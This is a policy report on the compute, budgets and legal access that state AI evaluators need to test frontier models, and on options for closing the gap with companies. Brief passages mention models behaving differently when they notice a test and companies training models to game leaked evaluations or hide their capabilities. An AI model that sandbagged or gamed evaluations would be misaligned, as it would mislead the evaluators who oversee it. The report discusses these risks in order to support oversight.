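In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the tokens adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further point takes more tokens than the last. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about five points per doubling, so the next five points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt (own calculation).

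More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model that AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget. The gains seem largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, but METR's results suggest that the gains may not continue for every kind of software task.

AISI also compared the length of 289 cyber and software tasks with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve each one. A task ten times as long took roughly five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is that a minute of human work takes thousands of tokens, an hour takes millions and a week takes billions.

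The figure of a billion tokens for a week-long task may be too high. A working week is 40 hours, so the task should need at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour-long one. It would reach a billion only if the hour-long task took 25 million. In one AISI exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, models first succeeded with a budget of 30 million tokens. A 40-hour task might therefore need only 60 million (own calculations). But a model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which agents rebuild existing programs. An evaluator planning week-long tasks should probably allow for anything from 60 million tokens to more than a billion.

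Existing tests also become too easy. The longest task in AISI's set of narrow cyber tests takes a person 12 hours. AISI found that by May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were succeeding almost every time on the longest tasks, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI needs longer tasks to tell such models apart, and experts have to write those tasks before anyone can run models on them.

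### Four state evaluators

The table compares AISI with its American, European and Japanese counterparts. The European and Japanese figures date from 2025, except for the EU's legal powers.

| Body | Money | Staff | Compute | Access before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025/26 | More than 100 technical staff | Priority on national machines | Voluntary |
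| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $11 million, with $28 million requested for 2027 | Very small | No reserved time known | Voluntary |
| EU AI Office | €9 million tender for outside technical help | About 125, for all its duties | No reserved time known | Can demand access to models on the EU market |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Part of a state IT agency | About 30 | No reserved time known | Voluntary |

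AISI is by far the best equipped for testing. But its parent department, DSIT (2025), planned to give it a flat £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, enough to maintain current operations. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced another £120 million without giving a period (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over four years, that would raise the planned budget by half, to £90 million a year. OpenAI planned to spend about £60 million on compute every 14 hours in 2026 (own calculations).

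AISI's *About* advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public compute. That figure is the value of whole national programmes, including an unfinished supercomputer in Edinburgh, and AISI doesn't publish how many hours of compute it gets. If AISI got a tenth of Isambard-AI, it would have about 540 H100e, enough to run 34 copies of a trillion-parameter open-weight model (own illustration).

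The American centre has much less money than AISI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out a plan to raise its budget from $11 million to $28 million. The extra money would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological risks, and for studies of Chinese models. Even $28 million is about a third of AISI's planned £60 million (own calculation).

The centre's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that it has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Unpublished tests may still inform the government, but outside researchers can't check them or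 build on them.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it through an interface or other technical means, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies that refuse. But most of the office's staff do other work, such as writing guidance and supporting European AI companies, so it may struggle to use these powers without outside testers.

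Japan's institute has concentrated on testing guides, and it signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in 2025. Small institutes like this one can save money by using tools that others have built. Several national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

### Seventeen days without early access

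AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The stated reason was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

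The White House reversed its request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) calls the reversal a sign of a softer American position on international safety work. The interruption was short, but AISI could not have avoided it with a larger budget or more chips. During those weeks it could still have tested open-weight models, which trail the best closed models by four to seven months in AISI's cyber tests.

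### Which tests need more than an interface

Evaluators can run many of the most important tests with only an interface to the model. To find out whether a model can break into a network, an evaluator has to give it a network to attack and enough tokens. It helps if the company also provides a version without the usual refusals, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do.

Other questions require more access, and sometimes much more compute. The table gives rough costs for a trillion-parameter model, using the same chip prices as for academic safety research (own calculations).

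| Question | Access needed | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do something dangerous? | Interface, ideally without refusals | Thousands to millions of dollars in tokens |
| Can attackers get around its safeguards? | Interface to the version on sale | Similar, plus skilled human testers |
| Could an attacker retrain it to be dangerous? | Weights, or an interface for further training | 200 H100s for a week, or $66,000 to $151,000 |
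| Does it behave differently when it notices a test? | Preferably its internal states | At least 16 H100s |
| Did the developer train it as claimed? | Training data, code and saved versions | Up to the cost of the whole run |

The last row is the only one that comes close to frontier scale. Repeating a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 70 million H100-hours and cost $136 million to $314 million. Developers save copies of a model during training, so an evaluator could instead repeat a sample of short stretches between saved copies and compare the results. Repeating 1% of the run would cost $1.4 million to $3.1 million and take all of Isambard-AI about five days (own calculations).

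This kind of check would work only if the company handed over its data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. The results would also differ slightly on other chips, so the evaluator would have to decide how large a difference is suspicious. Without the data and code, a government can't verify a statement like Kaplan's that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

Tests of whether AI can do AI research need chips as well as tokens, because the agent has to run experiments. A test the size of TasteVal, with eight tasks and ten attempts per task at up to 40 H100-hours each, would cost at most $14,400. A single experiment using 10,000 H100s for a week would cost $3.3 million to $7.6 million, and running it on Isambard-AI would occupy the machine for 13 days (own calculations). Public machines would be most useful for tests between these two sizes.

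### Relying on the company under test

When an evaluator tests a closed model through its interface, the model runs on chips that its developer owns or rents. Public machines could run open-weight models, graders and monitors, but the evaluator would need the developer's help to test the closed model.

The company therefore controls how fast the evaluator can work. The 100-million-token attempt that Bowley describes took around ten hours. At that speed, 2,000 attempts would take 20,000 hours, so an evaluator with a week before release would need to run about 120 agents at once. If the company capped the evaluator at 12 agents, the work would take about ten weeks (own calculations).

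Even an unlimited budget wouldn't solve the problem for the longest tasks, because each step depends on the one before. At the same speed, an attempt of a billion tokens would take about four days. An evaluator with one week could run many attempts in parallel, but couldn't complete a second set based on what the first one showed (own calculation).

Running the tests on company chips also risks revealing the questions to the company. A company that recorded them could train its next model to do well on them, or to hide what it can do. Contracts can forbid this, but an evaluator without access to the company's systems would struggle to detect a breach.

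Free credits can also make an evaluator dependent on the companies it tests. The British government is investing £100 million in its new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million in credits. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats and isn't meant to test the two companies. But an evaluator that depended on credits to the same extent could put most of its computing budget at risk by publishing a critical report.

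Outside the EU, a company can still decide whether a state evaluator sees its model before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by companies or by vendors that companies choose, which goes too far because AISI is neither.

### How quickly the need could grow

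Most testing now takes so little compute that the gap between public and private machines hardly matters for it. AISI could pay for 40 rounds of tests a year with a fifth of its planned £60 million, assuming 50 million tokens per attempt at $4 per million. At a billion tokens per attempt, the same money would pay for two rounds (own calculations).

If the length of the tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow 5.9-fold a year, and tokens per attempt would grow about 3.5- to 5.9-fold a year. If token prices also fall as fast as the cost of AI chips has, so that each dollar buys 30% more tokens every year, the $200,000 round of tests would cost $10 million to $83 million by the end of 2030 (own calculation). The upper figure is slightly more than AISI's planned yearly budget before the extra £120 million, but less than 0.2% of what OpenAI planned to spend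 on compute in 2026.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. Agents are taking on larger tasks, and they may also be spending more on compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Either one raises the evaluator's costs. If larger tasks explain most of the rise, agents will stay cheap compared with human experts, which makes their abilities more worrying.

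Evaluators can limit that bill by running fewer of the longest tests. Twenty tasks with five attempts each, at a billion tokens per attempt and $4 per million tokens, would cost $400,000 (own calculation). However, 100 attempts are more likely than 2,000 to miss a rare success. AISI is also trying to predict the results of long attempts from shorter ones. If that works, costs could grow much more slowly than task length.

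Testing unreleased models could raise the need for compute faster than longer tasks do. Companies use their newest models internally before they sell them, and those models may already be writing code or running experiments before release. Testing one unreleased model at each of the five frontier developers every month would take 60 rounds a year. At $4 per million tokens, this would cost $24 million with 50 million tokens per attempt and $480 million with a billion, which is six times AISI's planned yearly budget (own calculations).

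Even $480 million is less than 1% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. The companies could easily supply that much compute, but most governments would need far larger testing budgets to pay for it. Governments would also need permission to test the models, and the EU's powers may not extend to a model that a company never puts on the European market.

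## Should states buy compute, or access to private compute and models?

Governments that want to test frontier models would gain more from a legal right to examine them than from buying chips, and securing that right would cost far less. Research that trains new models needs chips, and governments can provide them most quickly by reserving time on machines they already own. A large public laboratory could do work that neither approach allows, but with the funding its advocates request, it would probably still trail the frontier companies by more than a year in 2030.

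### Build a public laboratory

The economic case for public compute starts from public goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others. Nagar and Eaves argue that universities produce such goods, mainly scientific knowledge, but earn little from them and so can't afford many chips. That is a good reason to pay for research, but it doesn't settle who should own the machines. An hour on a GPU is not itself a public good, because when one group uses it, another can't.

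The most detailed proposal is for a European laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) estimates it would need €30–35 billion over its first three years. The Parliament Magazine's *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* compares this to a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund. The laboratory would have its own research teams and also fund outside groups. Member countries would control it, and the UK, Switzerland and Canada could join the European founders.

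Its mission would be to make general-purpose AI that people can trust. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank behind the plan, argues that Europe can't count on foreign companies, or on regulation alone, to solve this problem. Petropoulos and colleagues consider the EU's AI factories useful for start-ups and academics but too small and scattered for frontier work.

The think tank's request for chips shows how quickly such a plan can fall behind. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki asked for about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, on at most five campuses, so that Europe could compete with the leading companies by 2026. Each superchip contains two Blackwell chips, so the request comes to about 1 million H100e. Meta Superintelligence Labs had that much at the end of 2025. By the end of 2026, the same amount is a little over a quarter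 of the average frontier developer's compute (own calculations).

A laboratory founded now would get more chips for the same money, but its rivals would be much larger. The upper budget of €35 billion is about $40 billion. If the laboratory spent $30 billion of that on chips and buildings in 2029, at about $13,000 per H100e, it would have 2.3 million H100e. That would cut the forecast gap for 2030 from about 280 to 66 (own calculations).

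The laboratory would then have as much compute as the average frontier developer had in mid-2026. If methods kept improving three- to sixfold a year and the laboratory knew all of them, its models would be 1.3 to 1.9 years behind the frontier. If it learned each method a year late, they would be 2.1 to 2.5 years behind (own calculations, using the lag formula given earlier).

Given that lag, a serious objection is that the laboratory might spend tens of billions of euros on models weaker than the open-weight ones it could download, the best of which trail the frontier by only a few months. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that the best-funded competitors don't always win, and point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that did well with relatively few resources. The laboratory could also publish its training data, its failed experiments and every saved version of a model, which companies rarely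 do. Safety researchers could find this record more useful than a high benchmark score.

Others doubt that Europe's existing public machines are a good foundation. Bruegel's *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024) argued that the EU's supercomputing network was not suited to building AI models. *Compute for Good* predicted that EuroHPC would do little to help companies that want to train frontier models, partly because they couldn't get a large enough share of the machines. Advocates of a new laboratory want a separate institution because they agree with much of this criticism.

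European governments have so far agreed to a much smaller project. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. It will combine public computing capacity and private investment in one research laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports more than €1 billion in initial funding and a start in the second quarter of 2027. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026).

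EFAI will get 100 million GPU-hours a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report. That equals about 11,400 chips running all year, or half as many as JUPITER has. If the chips are H100s and a tenth of the GPU-hours go to one final training run, that run could use about twice as much compute as Apertus did (own calculations). EFAI therefore won't train models near the frontier through scale alone. Its stated aim is to study new designs, such as models of the physical world, for which scale may matter less.

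The Commission's scientific advisers made a smaller proposal for a shared facility to help academics use AI in their research. Science|Business reports that critics found the proposal too narrow and too spread out, and said it lacked a concrete budget.

Some European proposals measure success by the continent's share of all AI compute. A group that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to have 15% of the world's AI data centre capacity by 2030, up from about 5% (Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*). That would be about 66 million H100e, based on the world supply projected earlier (own calculation). Companies would own most of this capacity, so Europe could reach the target and leave its researchers no better off.

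### Reserve public machines for a few large projects

Governments could support large safety experiments without buying anything, by guaranteeing a few teams a share of existing machines. EFAI is the closest example, though it covers more than safety.

If governments reserved a tenth of the 150,000 H100e in open public machines for safety researchers, those researchers would get about 131 million H100-hours a year, 30 times as much as under the earlier assumption that they receive 1% of AI researchers' time. Split among five projects, this would be enough for each to do about six training runs the size of Apertus every year. A team could then compare several 70-billion-parameter models trained on different data and repeat some runs to check whether the differences were due to chance, which Tice and colleagues did not have the resources to do even at 7 billion parameters (own calculations).

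This would take months rather than years to set up, and most of that time would go to changing the operators' rules on long jobs. Other users, such as climate scientists and chemists, would lose computing time worth about $256 million a year at $1.95 an hour (own calculation).

Small safety studies don't need this much compute. At 5,000 H100-hours each, the reserve would cover 26,000 of them a year (own calculation), far more than the field has people to carry out. Supporters of many small awards can fairly object that small studies have produced much of what is known, and that a committee may choose the wrong five projects. A stronger reason for caution is that nobody knows yet whether five teams have experiments that deserve so much time. Governments could start with one or two projects and return unused hours to the general queue.

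### Require companies to share compute

A government could also require companies to reserve a percentage of their compute for outside research. The reserved amount would grow as the companies added compute, unlike a machine that a government buys once. At the end of 2025, 1% of the five frontier developers' compute was about 61,000 H100e, which would have cost them around $1 billion a year at $1.95 per H100e-hour. On the central forecast, 1% will be 2 million H100e in 2030, nearly three times as much as all open public machines combined (own calculations).

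The drawback of using private compute is that researchers would run their experiments on machines owned by the companies they may want to criticise. A company could watch the work or give outsiders its oldest chips. States could avoid this by charging the companies money and renting chips from someone else, but the charge would look like a tax, and companies would probably oppose it as one.

A government can set conditions more easily when it already pays for part of a data centre. Kapoor (2026), in *Europe’s AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure*, argues that developers should open publicly funded computing to researchers and smaller firms. The EU could do this with its gigafactories. According to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, the call for bids opened in July 2026 and covers up to seven sites and €30 billion, but only about €1 billion is firm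 and the chips will still be American. If all seven sites opened with 100,000 Blackwells each, reserving a tenth of their capacity would provide 177,000 H100e, more than today's open machines combined (own calculation). The EU would have to write that share into the contracts before it chose the winners.

### Open the models to researchers and governments

More compute doesn't help researchers who can't examine the model they want to study. A law could stop companies from closing the accounts of people who test models in good faith, give approved researchers access to new models before release, and protect their right to publish. This would cost the state almost nothing. Companies could also run outsiders' experiments on a closed model's internal activity without handing over its weights, much as the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) does with open models.

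The main risk is that an outsider with early access leaks a trade secret or a dangerous technique. Vetting researchers and letting them work only on the company's systems would reduce this risk, but both measures would give the company or the state more power to decide who does the research.

American bills in 2026 have focused on testing by or for the government. The table compares three bills, as described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), with a draft that Anthropic showed to lawmakers. None of them is law.

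| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Advanced models need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
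| Anthropic's draft | Confidential proposal | Registered evaluators, whom companies may pay | Government can block only certain imminent risks of mass harm |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to solve the access problem. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release, so a government could see systems that no outsider can now examine. Representative Celeste Maloy, the act's Republican backer, says it would bring "an outside set of eyes" to companies' work (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

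Placing ten evaluators at each of the five frontier developers would cost about $17 million a year in pay, even at company salaries of $335,000 each (own calculation), and the companies could supply the compute. An earlier bill would have given the American testing centre $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 (Your AI Reference, *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act*, 2026), over three times the $28 million requested for 2027. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced that bill's rules for frontier developers as the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July (*Congress moves at tech pace*).

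Supporters of the FRONTIER Act prefer private testers because the technology changes faster than laws do. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that backs the bill, wants a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes (Capitol Releases). But verifiers that depend on the companies they test for business may hesitate to fail them. Anthropic's draft tries to prevent this by forbidding payment that depends on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This would stop a company from paying for a pass, but the company could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next time. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for mandatory, independent audits.

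There are only about five frontier developers, so the government could do the testing itself if the American testing centre had enough staff. Its evaluators wouldn't depend on the companies for business, but public and private testers would both need better methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the severe-risk evaluations and audits in a proposed federal framework rely on methods that don't exist yet. Access to the newest models won't produce those methods by itself, but it should help evaluators develop them.

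Time is a bigger problem for the SAFE AI Act. Emergency powers would start almost at once, but most measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, evaluators would enter the companies around the end of 2028. Congress may also weaken the bill before passing it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state AI bills had gained little support, while more modest ones that copied industry practice had become law. Meanwhile, a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

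### Use Europe's legal powers and bargaining position

The EU can already get access under existing law. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand to examine models on the European market and appoint independent experts to test them. A university team could therefore study a closed model on the Commission's behalf, but not solely for its own research. The Commission can use this power when it lacks the information to judge whether a company is complying, or to investigate systemic risks. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover.

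These powers would be of little use if a company kept its best models out of Europe. RAND Europe (2025) therefore recommends "strategic indispensability", which means building things AI companies need so that the EU can negotiate access to their compute and models. Europe already has one such asset in ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Experts the AI Office consulted also named Europe's large market and industrial base as sources of leverage, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*.

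A threat to withhold ASML's machines would be hard to carry out because doing so would hurt ASML, slow chip production everywhere and invite retaliation from Washington. A more modest and plausible strategy is for Europe to offer companies sites, power and permits in return for researchers' time and early access to models. The 17-day hold on British testing shows why some bargaining power is useful even among allies.

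### Slow the companies down

Limits on private growth would narrow the gap without any public purchase. The SAFE AI Act's limits could apply to development inputs, possibly including compute, as well as to capabilities. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go further, permanently banning superintelligence and creating a Cabinet department to enforce the ban (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

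If a law froze the five companies' compute at the end of 2027 while public machines still grew to 700,000 H100e by the end of 2030, the ratio of the companies' compute to public compute would then be about 66. If the freeze began a year later, when most of the SAFE AI Act might take effect, the ratio would be about 119. Both are much lower than the forecast of 280, but even the earlier freeze would leave the gap wider than it was in 2025 (own calculations).

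The freeze at the end of 2027 has the same effect on the ratio as the €35 billion laboratory, but it would help researchers differently, mainly by giving them time to study existing models before the next ones arrive. It wouldn't give outside researchers more chips, though falling demand might make chips cheaper. A limit on capabilities alone might not change the ratio, since companies could keep buying chips to serve more customers.

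Compute would take years to move to other countries, because most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. This weakens the usual objection to slowing down, which is that development would move abroad. But the effect on the gap alone would hardly justify the economic cost of slowing down, so the case for it has to rest on the dangers of the models.

### Spend on people, data and open models

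Some critics would not try to close the gap in chips. Bertelsmann Stiftung warns that Europe could spend billions on AI and become more dependent on proprietary systems. It proposes treating AI as public digital infrastructure at every stage, from compute to the finished service. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends that governments hire AI experts at close to industry pay, because all its other recommendations depend on technical staff. The same think tank also wants a CERN for AI, so the two ideas can go together.

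Governments could hire many researchers for a small share of what it would cost to hold the compute gap at its 2025 level. Hiring 1,000 researchers at $335,000 each would cost $335 million a year, while holding the gap would cost $17 billion a year. That $17 billion would pay for about 50,000 researchers, probably far more than governments could find. Governments could also afford to train open models. A training run the size of Apertus costs $9 million to $20 million in compute, excluding experiments (own calculations). Publishing the full training data would supply something that companies leave out.

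However, researchers who lack chips may leave. Stanford HAI reports that new AI PhDs were equally likely to go to universities and companies in 2011, but that nearly 70% went to companies by 2020. Compute was one of the attractions, and pay was another. Higher public salaries would remove the pay advantage, and reserving time on existing machines for large projects would let staff use them more effectively. For a government with a few hundred million dollars a year, spending first on people and open models looks better than buying a new supercomputer, provided that it already has a machine to share.

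### The options compared

The costs and dates combine the figures above, and the ratings are this report's own judgements.

| Option | Public cost | Likely start | Independence from companies | Use for research | Use for state testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared laboratory | €30–35 billion over three years | About 2029 | High, apart from the chips | High | Low for closed models |
| Reserved time on public machines | No new money, but other fields lose time | Within a year | High | High for training experiments | Low for closed models |
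| Company compute set-aside | Low, but about $1 billion a year to companies for each 1% | Uncertain, needs a law | Low, unless companies pay cash | High | Medium |
| Protected access for researchers | Very low | Uncertain, needs a law | Medium | High for closed models | Medium |
| Government evaluators inside companies | Tens of millions of dollars a year | About the end of 2028 under the SAFE AI Act | Medium | Low, unless they publish | High |
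| Limits on private growth | Hard to estimate | About the end of 2028 under the SAFE AI Act | High | Indirect | Indirect, through more time |
| Staff, data and open models | $335 million a year for 1,000 researchers | One to two years | High | High | High, if staff have access |

### Where the supporters disagree

People who want a large laboratory tend to believe safety research needs models near the frontier, while those who would rather fund staff tend to think open models are close enough to it. The evidence is mixed, since some of the safety results described earlier carried over to larger models and others didn't. Companies could help settle the disagreement at little expense by repeating outsiders' experiments on closed models and publishing how many results hold.

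Supporters also make different guesses about the future supply of open-weight models. If strong open-weight models continue to be released, a public laboratory's models will look expensive for what they can do. If the releases stop, governments that had relied on downloading these models would need years to build machines and experienced teams.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their lead comes from unpublished methods. €35 billion would buy a predictable amount of progress if the lead comes mostly from chips. If it comes mostly from know-how, the same money could produce a laboratory that uses its chips much less well than its rivals do, and hiring from the companies would matter more than the number of chips bought.

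The argument over evaluators depends on whether governments can hire people skilled enough to find what a company has missed, and keep them from becoming too friendly with that company. No government has placed permanent evaluators at several frontier developers, so Congress would learn more from a trial at one or two companies than from further debate about private verifiers.

Timing may matter most, because a laboratory that opens in 2029 or a law that takes effect at the end of 2028 will not help with models released before those dates. Anyone who expects the most dangerous systems within two years has reason to prefer measures that can start now, such as reserved machine time, negotiated access and the EU's existing powers. Someone who expects slower progress can wait for a laboratory to be built.
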